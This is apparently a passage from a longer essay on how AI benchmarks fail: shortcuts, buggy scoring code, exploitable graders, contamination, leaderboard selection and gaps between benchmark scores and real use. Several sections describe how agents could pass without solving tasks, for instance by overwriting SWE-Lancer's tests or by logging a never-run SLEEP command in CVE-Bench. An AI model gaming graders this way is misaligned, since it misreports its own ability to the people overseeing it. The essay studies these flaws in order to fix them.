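The task became easier with images, since options from other questions rarely fit the picture, but without images the score fell steadily to chance. The question itself hadn't changed, and often it only asked for the diagnosis, so GPT-5 must have been getting its clues from the original set of options. It may have seen that set before, or it may have picked out the right option because the wrong ones were variations on it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

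In the third experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 items with ones that matched a wrong option, so that option became the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They conclude that the models relied on learned associations between images and answers rather than properly interpreting the images.

GPT-5's score of 51.7% on the changed images shows that it often used the new image. If it had ignored the changes and repeated its old answers, it would have scored at most 16.7%, because 83.3% of those answers were right for the original images and therefore wrong under the new key. Part of the fall may have come from harder images, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Counting how often each model repeated its old answer would show how much of the fall came from ignoring the change.

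### When the experiment itself is faulty

An experiment on a benchmark depends on code for editing the items and scoring the answers, and mistakes in that code can produce convincing results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented the mistakes they made while testing five safety benchmarks on two small open models. They made three kinds of edit. Changes of format and rewordings that kept the meaning shouldn't have affected the score, but changes to the property being tested usually should have. For each model and benchmark, they calculated a ratio:

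ratio = change after edits that should matter / largest change after edits that shouldn't

The denominator is at least 0.01 to avoid division by zero. A high ratio suggests that the score responds mainly to what the benchmark is meant to test. For the model Qwen on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the final figures were 1.000 and 0.077, which give a ratio of 13.

One of the format edits gave the answer options a different style of label. Li and colleagues had updated one piece of code to use the new labels, but the prompts used for scoring came from a separate file that still had the old ones. On TruthfulQA and on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, none of the format edits reached the scored prompts. The models gave identical answers to identical prompts, so they looked perfectly robust. Nearly all the edits had appeared to work in a check against the updated code.

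Li and colleagues introduced another error while fixing the first. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements, and their new scorer compared the probabilities of two possible answers. But it had access only to the model's 50 most likely next words, and on most items neither answer was among them. In those cases the scorer always defaulted to the more common label. Format changes and rewordings had no effect, while the edits that should matter appeared to change the score by 0.2. The formula gives a ratio of 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, which looks excellent even though the score mostly didn't depend on the model's output. The researchers noticed the error only when they looked at the raw probabilities.

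After all the repairs, seven of the ten verdicts had changed. Li and colleagues draw no conclusions about the benchmarks. They tested only two models on 200 items per benchmark, so they can't say how common such mistakes are elsewhere. Anyone running this kind of experiment can check for the first error by comparing the exact text the model receives before and after an edit.

Even a correct experiment requires a decision about what should affect the answer. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when the question mentions a different social group. Qwen's answers didn't change at all, but this is poor evidence of fairness because the model scored only 34% on questions with three options, no better than guessing.

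### An agent that does nothing

Researchers can test an agent benchmark with an agent that returns an empty response, the counterpart of a blind guess. Zhu and colleagues tried this on τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The empty-response agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

It passed because of how the grader treats impossible requests:

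1. In some tasks, a customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and refuses.
2. A correct refusal leaves the airline's database unchanged, so the grader's expected result is the original database.
3. For these tasks, the grader doesn't require any particular words in the reply.
4. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so the grader passes it.

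The chance level is therefore 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks, where fewer requests are impossible. A second trivial agent, which printed the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks, because in a few tasks the grader only checks whether the reply contains certain text.

The GPT-4o agent could have solved anywhere from none of the possible tasks to 56% of them (35 out of every 62), depending on how many of its passes came from impossible tasks. The item-level results would show where in that range it falls. A grader that also checked whether the agent had looked up the booking and told the customer no would remove most of the ambiguity.

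### Weak tests and unguarded answers

In other benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found faults by asking what a wrong solution would need to do to pass. KernelBench tests whether models can write correct and fast code for graphics processors. Its grader runs the model's code and a reference version on random numbers and compares the results, but it never varies the shape of the data or how the data are arranged in memory. Some of the functions also give the same result for almost any input. One turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and then averages them. The average depends only on the length of the list, so code that ignored the numbers could pass.

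To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of published solutions and write further tests. They checked these tests by hand, then ran them on the full set of solutions. The original grader had overstated the share of correct solutions by 31 percentage points.

CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues were revising, tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader only checked whether the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by including the command in a place where it never ran. This inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server, but it also passed if it contacted the server directly. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious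 because agents kept passing, and success rates fell by 10 points when they fixed this.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. An agent couldn't read the tests, but it could overwrite them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, also got near-perfect scores on several agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

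Faults in a benchmark can also lower scores, and an agent that does nothing won't reveal those faults. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some on live websites. Of its 46 Chrome tasks, 13 had stopped working because the websites had changed, and one leading agent's score on the Chrome section was 28 points too low. A program that already has the right solutions can catch such faults, because it should pass every task.

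Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers the tasks, the grading and how developers report results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity, so at least four had both. They chose the ten for their popularity and variety, so the counts can't be generalized to all agent benchmarks. Of the ten, only GAIA came with results for anything like a trivial agent, in this case a search engine.

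### From a possible shortcut to one that a model used

A model may not use a shortcut even if the benchmark contains one. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the hidden test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 points on average. The questions must therefore contain strong clues to the answers. But the leading models scored lower even with the X-rays, so they can't have been using those clues fully, and the experiment doesn't show whether they used them at all.

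In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) looked for more direct evidence in language inference. They took items that a system could solve by a shortcut and edited the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that a different label became correct. In one item, the premise puts a girl and an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis says that she is riding the ox in a desert. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her across the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which would now be wrong.

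The model they tested, RoBERTa, usually changed its answer correctly. It got 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI items right for five of the six possible changes of label, but only 42% for the change from possibly true to definitely true. It evidently used the premise much of the time, even though its training data was full of clues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and ways of using models, and found that some models do rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

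Comparing a model's answers with and without an image is weaker evidence, because if the answers match, the model may have ignored the image or the image may have confirmed what the text already suggested. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore looks in the model's internal activity for signs that it ignored the image. But the researchers still had to label their examples by comparing answers with and without the image, so their method has some of the same uncertainty.

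Researchers can often check how an agent passed a task. They can read its log to see whether it opened the file with the answers or overwrote the tests, and they can fix the flaw and rerun the agent to see how many passes depended on it. The evidence from CVE-Bench is strong because real agents' success rates fell after the repair. For KernelBench, the extra tests exposed faults in solutions that a real system had written. The 100% score on SWE-Lancer shows only what an agent could do, and researchers would need the logs of the agents on its leaderboard to find out whether any of them did it.

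## Comparing many models: new test sets, rankings and correlations

Taking the image out of a question shows how one model reaches its answer. Researchers can find other faults by comparing many models on a new copy of an old test, across several benchmarks, or item by item.

### A second ImageNet

For almost ten years, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same photographs from ImageNet. Scores rose steadily, but the models might only have become better at those particular photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could:

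1. They collected candidates from Flickr, the photo-sharing website that ImageNet's creators had searched, and took only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals.
2. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and picked those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency.
3. The grids also contained original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could choose new ones with matching selection frequencies.

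Every model scored lower on the new photographs, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed.

| Model | Original score | New score | Drop | Place, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1st, 3rd |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4th, 1st |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21st, 21st |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43rd, 44th |
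| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64th, 64th |

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in scores and were left with one, that the new photographs were harder. Bad luck in the choice of photographs could account for only about one point. If years of tuning on the original photographs had inflated the old scores, the newest models, which came out of the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones. A gain of one point on the old set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one.

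But the two sets had nearly the same average selection frequency, 0.71 for the originals and 0.73 for the new photographs, so the new ones should have been no harder to recognise. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to the matching. They compared it to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of trick coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match the trick coins, but further flips would show that they are fair.

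The same thing happened with the photographs. Many of the Flickr candidates were unclear, and some of these got a high selection frequency by luck because only about ten workers had judged each one. When Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new workers per photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

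More workers reduce this bias but never quite remove it. In a simplified model that Engstrom and colleagues use, the new set behaves like a mixture of properly matched photographs and photographs from the unfiltered pool. The share from the pool is

*c* / (*n* + *c*)

where *n* is the number of workers who judge each photograph and *c* depends on how widely selection frequencies vary. With *c* = 4, the value in one of their illustrations, ten workers leave 29% of the set looking like the unfiltered pool, and 40 workers leave 9%. Anyone who copies a benchmark by matching a noisy measure of difficulty can make this mistake.

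### A second GSM8K

Language models raised another worry, contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in GSM8K, the set of school word problems that contains the soda problem. For a matching set, GSM1k, people wrote 1,205 new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps.

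A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer. The team discarded any problem where the two answers differed, about a third of the 2,108 drafts. Another review removed 44 more. The team chose the final problems so that their answers matched those in GSM8K in size, since models do worse with large numbers.

The models whose scores fell most did 8 points worse on the new problems. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. These uneven drops made the ranking less stable than on ImageNetV2, because a model that loses 6 points falls behind one that started 5 points lower and loses nothing.

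Even the models whose scores fell most could solve many problems they had never seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of GSM1k, about as many problems as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Phi-2 could not have reached its GSM8K score by memorization alone, although that score overstated its ability.

### Telling contamination from a harder test

A lower score on a new test may mean that the model had seen the old one or that the new one is harder. Zhang and colleagues first checked the difficulty with people. Fourteen annotators solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. Others tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These results suggest that the two sets are similar, though a comparison with 14 people could easily miss a modest difference in difficulty.

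They also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. These models are a good control in principle because they can't have seen the old problems, but they solve so few problems of either kind that their scores would barely differ even if one set were harder.

Comparing models that had the same score on the old set provides better evidence. If the new problems were simply harder, these models should lose about the same amount. On GSM1k, some models lost several points while others with similar GSM8K scores lost none, which greater difficulty doesn't explain. On ImageNetV2, by contrast, a model's old score predicted its new one very closely.

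A model that has seen a passage tends to give it a higher probability than one that hasn't. Zhang and colleagues found that models which gave the GSM8K test problems a higher probability also tended to have larger drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.6 (reported as its square, 0.36). The link is moderate, so exposure to the exact problems probably explains only part of the gap. A developer can also inflate a GSM8K score by testing many versions of a model and choosing the best, even if none of them saw the test problems in training.

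A model whose score doesn't drop on the new test may still have been trained on the old one. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family that did equally well on both sets. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test problems out of only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has memorised the old ones.

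### Rewritten tests and secret ones

Writing a matching test set is slow, so some researchers alter existing items instead. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) does this for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. It changes the wording, length or language of the test material and ranks the models again.

The study measures how well two rankings agree with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, it is

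tau = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that as many pairs of models switch places as keep them. For English texts the average was 0.555, so about 22% of pairs switched places. For multilingual data it was 0.761, or about 12% of pairs. Rankings agreed more closely across repeated runs of the same kind of rewriting, so randomness in the rewriting isn't the main cause of the switches. But the result doesn't show that the original items had leaked. Lengthening or translating a text can change which ability matters most, and a model may really be better at one version than the other.

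Benchmark designers can also keep their questions secret from the start. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They conclude that secrecy alone doesn't keep a benchmark useful, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 were private. The study also measured how closely the top scores were bunched at one time, not how quickly they had converged. And a private benchmark can saturate because models have learned to do the task, so saturation is little evidence of whether secrecy prevents contamination.

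Their measure of saturation is itself rather sensitive to one choice. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the sampling error of that gap:

index = exp(−(gap / error)²)

An index near 1 means that the top five models are hard to tell apart. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its number of items. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 88%. The formula treats the benchmark as having 100 items and gives an index of about 0.8, which counts as high saturation. If it used all 10,000 items, the gap would be more than four times the error and the index would be practically zero.

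Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. When they used the full number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category. Their main finding, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, therefore depends heavily on the formula. Their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated also depends at least partly on the formula, because it gives larger benchmarks a smaller error.

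### The case for trusting the order

ImageNetV2 changed the models' scores a lot but their order very little. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, uses this kind of result to defend benchmarks. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the usual criticisms but argues that benchmarks have still driven progress because they rank models reliably, and he calls these rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

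There is strong evidence from image recognition that model rankings carry over between datasets. Models rank similarly on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures from only ten categories. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images, to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

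Recht and colleagues use a simple model of difficulty to help explain how scores can fall while rankings stay the same. It assumes that each AI model has a skill level, each photograph has a difficulty level, and the chance of a right answer depends only on skill minus difficulty. Harder photographs then lower every score but can't put a less skilled model ahead of a more skilled one. The argument fails if the new photographs require a different skill, or if some models have been exposed to the answers.

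Item audits give some further evidence that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. When Zhai and colleagues corrected Humanity's Last Exam, every score rose, but no model overtook another. A company that only wants to know which of two models is better can often use a flawed benchmark, as long as the flaws affect both models alike.

Other decisions depend on the score itself. If a safety rule required an image classifier to recognise at least 75% of photographs, ResNet-152 would pass on the original ImageNet, with 78.3%, but no model that Recht and colleagues tested would pass on ImageNetV2, where the best scored 72.2%. A regulator couldn't tell from the ranking which result to use, and a company could hardly use it to forecast how many mistakes its staff will have to correct. PNASNet stayed near the top of both lists, but its error rate was 17% on the old photographs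 and 28% on the new ones.

### Why the order is less stable for language models

Hardt thinks that rankings have become less reliable since the field's focus shifted from image classifiers to language models. The classifiers all learned from the same photographs, but developers train language models on different and often secret data. A weaker model can come out ahead because its training included more material like the test, which Hardt compares to a worse student having crammed for the exam.

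In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 fairly small open models on each of 24 benchmarks and compared every pair of rankings. The average Kendall's tau was 0.52, which means that, on average, two benchmarks ordered 24% of model pairs differently. They then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark, using example questions that weren't in the test, and ranked the models again. The average tau rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

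This supports the idea that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement. But the second ranking shows which model would be best after extra training, which is useful mainly to people who plan to train a model further. Someone who wants to use a model as it is needs the first ranking, which includes any advantage from preparation. The experiment also covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the leading commercial models are probably far larger.

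Combining many benchmarks into one ranking causes a different problem, which Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. Adding weak models can change which model comes first. Suppose that model A beats model B on one benchmark and B beats A on two others. B has the better average place, 1.33 to 1.67. Now add two weaker models, C and D:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average place |
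|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 2nd | 1.67 |
| B | 4th | 1st | 1st | 2.00 |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 2.67 |
| D | 3rd | 4th | 4th | 3.67 |

A now leads, although A and B give the same answers as before. Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this reversal, but benchmarks with widely spread scores would then have more influence on the result.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

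Chatbot Arena is built to produce rankings. Visitors to the website type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their games. On the Arena's scale, the chance that a model with score *A* beats one with score *B* is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

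A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models on the Arena and published only the results they chose. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first quarter of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

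The highest score among several versions overstates how good that version is, even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose that 27 versions have the same true score and that luck in the voting gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version will on average look about 20 points better than it is. The expected gain is about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten and 22 with 50, so most of it comes from the first few attempts.

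In a small experiment, the Cohere researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. When they submitted two versions that differed slightly in training, the scores were 1059 and 1097. A company that could publish only the higher score would gain several places in either case, even though the two models in the first case were identical.

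The Arena's operators disputed the size of the effect. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by up to 100 points, because the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. Singh and colleagues give two figures for this simulation, about 100 points for ten versions and about 50 for 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping a company find its best version is a proper use of a benchmark. In LMArena's own simulation, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

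The 11 points fit the calculation above quite well after adjusting for the number of votes. Near an even match, one percentage point in the share of votes won corresponds to about 7 points of score. After 1,200 votes, luck moves that share by about 1.4 percentage points, or about 10 points of score, which is the noise I assumed. After 3,000 votes, it moves the share by only about 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points of score.

 

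LMArena also points out that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error. This is expected, but it doesn't remove the bias, because a company that publishes the higher score is still publishing one raised by luck. New votes after the release reduce the bias. If luck raised a score by 20 points over the first 1,200 votes and has no effect on average over 2,000 new ones, about 7.5 of those points remain. When a developer has tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to label the model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

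LMArena defends the fairness of its testing policy by saying that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the system can handle. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address developers' selection of which scores to publish. He argued that developers who can test dozens of versions and hide the weaker results have a strong incentive to game the leaderboard, and that publishing the hidden scores would help people judge how well those developers are doing.

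### Agreement with the right measures

Researchers can also compare model rankings across benchmarks to help check what each one measures. If a benchmark measures mathematics, its rankings should agree closely with those from other mathematics benchmarks (convergent evidence) and less closely with those from, say, medical benchmarks (discriminant evidence). If they agree equally well with both, the scores give little reason to think the benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

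The researchers in the train-before-test study sorted its 24 benchmarks into six categories, which allows a rough check. The table compares the average tau between benchmarks in the same category with the highest average for any other category.

| Category | Agreement within the category | Highest agreement with another category |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 0.54 | 0.52 (mathematics) |
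| Commonsense reasoning | 0.68 | 0.65 (medicine) |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.66 (science) |
| Science | 0.66 | 0.67 (medicine) |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.64 (commonsense reasoning) |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.67 (science) |

In four of the six categories, benchmarks agreed with benchmarks from another category at least as well as with each other. Model rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed less with each other than with rankings on tests of common sense. Format may be part of the reason, since models have to write out an answer for GSM8K but mostly choose between options on the other benchmarks. After equal training, agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose to 0.84, higher than their agreement with any other category.

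Equal training also made the categories look more alike overall, with a single underlying factor accounting for 86% of the variation in scores. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the factor probably reflects in part that larger models do better at almost everything.

### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues combined models' results on general benchmarks into one capability score and compared it with the same models' results on safety benchmarks. Many safety scores largely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

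An invented example shows why agreement between two safety benchmarks isn't enough. Suppose their scores correlate 0.80 with each other, which looks like good convergent evidence, and 0.90 each with general capability. The partial correlation estimates how strongly they would be related among equally capable models:

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) = −0.05

Practically nothing is left. The two benchmarks agree because both follow capability, and they provide no evidence of a shared safety property beyond it.

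A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is invalid. A model that knows more may really give fewer false answers, which benefits users who want true answers, whatever the cause. The correlation matters most when someone claims that a particular safety technique worked, because a better base model could have produced the same improvement. Testing the same model with and without the technique is a much better way to check that claim.

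The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include. If the companies that build the most capable models also spend the most on safety training, the two scores will rise together even if neither ability causes the other. Adding capable models that had no safety training could weaken the correlation considerably, even though the benchmark stayed the same.

### Items that strong models fail and weak models pass

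Comparing models can also help identify individual flawed items. Strong models should usually do better than weak ones on a sound item. Test designers call the size of this difference the item's discrimination. A simple way to calculate it is to subtract the pass rate of the weaker half of the models from that of the stronger half.

In the soda problem, the right answer is 14 but the key says 11. If four of the five weakest models have memorised the key and pass, while four of the five strongest work out the right answer and fail, the item's discrimination is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. A negative value suggests that an expert should check the item.

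Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the same property more formally. In a common version, the chance that a model passes an item is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* the item's difficulty and *a* its discrimination. With *a* = 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time. With *a* = 0, every model has the same 50% chance, and with *a* = −1, stronger models do worse. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that simple pass rates need fewer assumptions and suit large, mixed collections of results, while item response theory has better statistical properties but usually assumes that one main ability determines the answers.

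*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the Stanford researchers whose work is described in *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, uses item statistics to choose which questions experts should review. The method needs results from many models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* covers 19 systems and 1,792 items but has only 39% of the possible results, an average of about seven per item. With so few results, one or two lucky guesses can make a sound item look flawed. Two systems, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, score exactly zero, although the closely related Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 16.5%. The zeros probably come from missing or faulty data, which would also distort the item statistics.

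Item discrimination can't help detect a wrong answer key when every model fails the item, because strong and weak models score the same on it. This is a serious gap for difficult benchmarks, where wrong keys tend to be concentrated among such items.

A sound item can also have low or negative discrimination because it tests something different from the rest. A mathematics benchmark might contain mostly algebra and a few geometry problems, and models that are strong at algebra may be poor at geometry. Deleting every item with low discrimination would remove the geometry problems. The benchmark would then look more consistent but cover less of mathematics, so an expert has to read the flagged items before anyone removes them.

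### High correlation, uncertain meaning

A correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If a faulty grader adds 15 points to every model's score, the benchmark's correlation with any other benchmark stays the same. Two benchmarks can also agree because they share a flaw. The medical benchmarks whose questions models could often answer without the images might rank models very similarly, but that wouldn't show that any of them tests whether models can read images.

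The correlation between two tests also depends on the range of models compared. A very small model will score below a very large one on almost any test, so a collection that includes both will produce high correlations. Buyers usually choose between models of similar strength, where the order is much less certain. Even on ImageNetV2, where the overall order was stable, the first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first.

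Correlations can also break down once developers train for one of the tests. ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 requests and uses another model to judge the answers. Its results correlate 98.6% with those of Chatbot Arena. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that a gain on ArenaHard doesn't demonstrate a gain on the Arena itself, where people judge the answers. Despite the high correlation, only new votes could show whether people preferred the retrained model's answers.

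## Comparing scores with results in use

Chatbot Arena's votes come from people who use the models, but a vote for the better of two answers doesn't show whether either answer helped anyone. Claims such as "this model helps programmers" and "this model could help an amateur make a virus" are predictions about what happens when people use a system. The most direct way to test them is to let people use the system and measure the result.

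Researchers rarely compare benchmark scores with results in use. In the review of 445 benchmark papers, only about 5% actually compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. One reason is the amount of work involved. In a biology trial described below, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. Field studies are also slow. A team at Oxford finished collecting data on medical chatbots in October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, by which time much newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

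### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified, which grades code repairs with software tests, suits this kind of check because its tasks come from projects whose maintainers decide which code to accept. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of the test results with maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 items. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it into the project and gave a reason if they wouldn't.

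Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches without saying which they were. All 47 had been merged before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which adjusts a raw rate of 34% to 50%. Patches that failed the software tests counted as rejected.

After the adjustment, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures are enough to work out the approximate averages behind them. If *G* is the benchmark score and *M* the raw acceptance rate, then

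*G* − *M* = 34.9 and *G* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2

which gives *M* ≈ 23% and *G* ≈ 58%. The maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The 68% baseline is the least certain number. It rests on only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the average gap would be 16 to 30 points, which is still large. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since they are part of the projects' history. That would have raised the baseline and exaggerated the gap.

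Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. If the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can fix a bug, only the second group are false passes. Both groups matter to someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model can take over 60% of a project's bug reports. To check that the maintainers weren't just being too strict, METR also counted a patch as good enough if they rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores still fell by roughly half.

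METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the faults. The reviewers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. METR also found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but calls this weak evidence because the difference depends on which models are included. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects fast progress to close even large gaps quickly.

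### One in 27, or more than half?

Counting every patch that failed the tests as a rejection is fair only if the tests rarely reject good work. METR had the maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 items, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one item (3.7%). Yet in February OpenAI had found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 items it audited, mostly tests that can reject a correct solution.

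The two samples were very different, and neither was random. OpenAI audited only items that its model o3 had repeatedly failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. METR's 31 patches came from three projects and were left over from a pilot and a later check.

The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether an item's tests or description were faulty, including whether the tests would reject a correct solution. METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong or badly written.

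A rough calculation shows that both results can be true. Suppose a model solves 58% of the 500 items and fails the other 210, including all 82 that OpenAI judged flawed.

1. Flawed items account for 82 of the 210 failures, or 39%.
2. If half of the model's patches for those items really fix the problem, about 20% of all its failures are undeserved.
3. Maintainers accept about 39% of the AI patches that pass the tests. If they accept these patches at the same rate, they would merge about 8% of all the failures, or two in 27.

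The "half" in the second step is a guess, but finding one such patch when two were expected is not surprising. With so few items, the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR's check is therefore decent evidence that its main result doesn't leave out many mergeable patches, but poor evidence that the benchmark's tests are fair.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

A programmer may care more about whether a tool saves time than whether its patches are mergeable. METR measured the effect of AI on working time in a randomised trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The leading models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own,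 and the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards the developers still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The maintainer study helps a little to explain this. If a patch passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge, someone still has to read it, find the fault and fix it.

In February, METR (2026) published the results of a second trial, which used newer tools and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In these results, a negative number means tasks took less time with AI.

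| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
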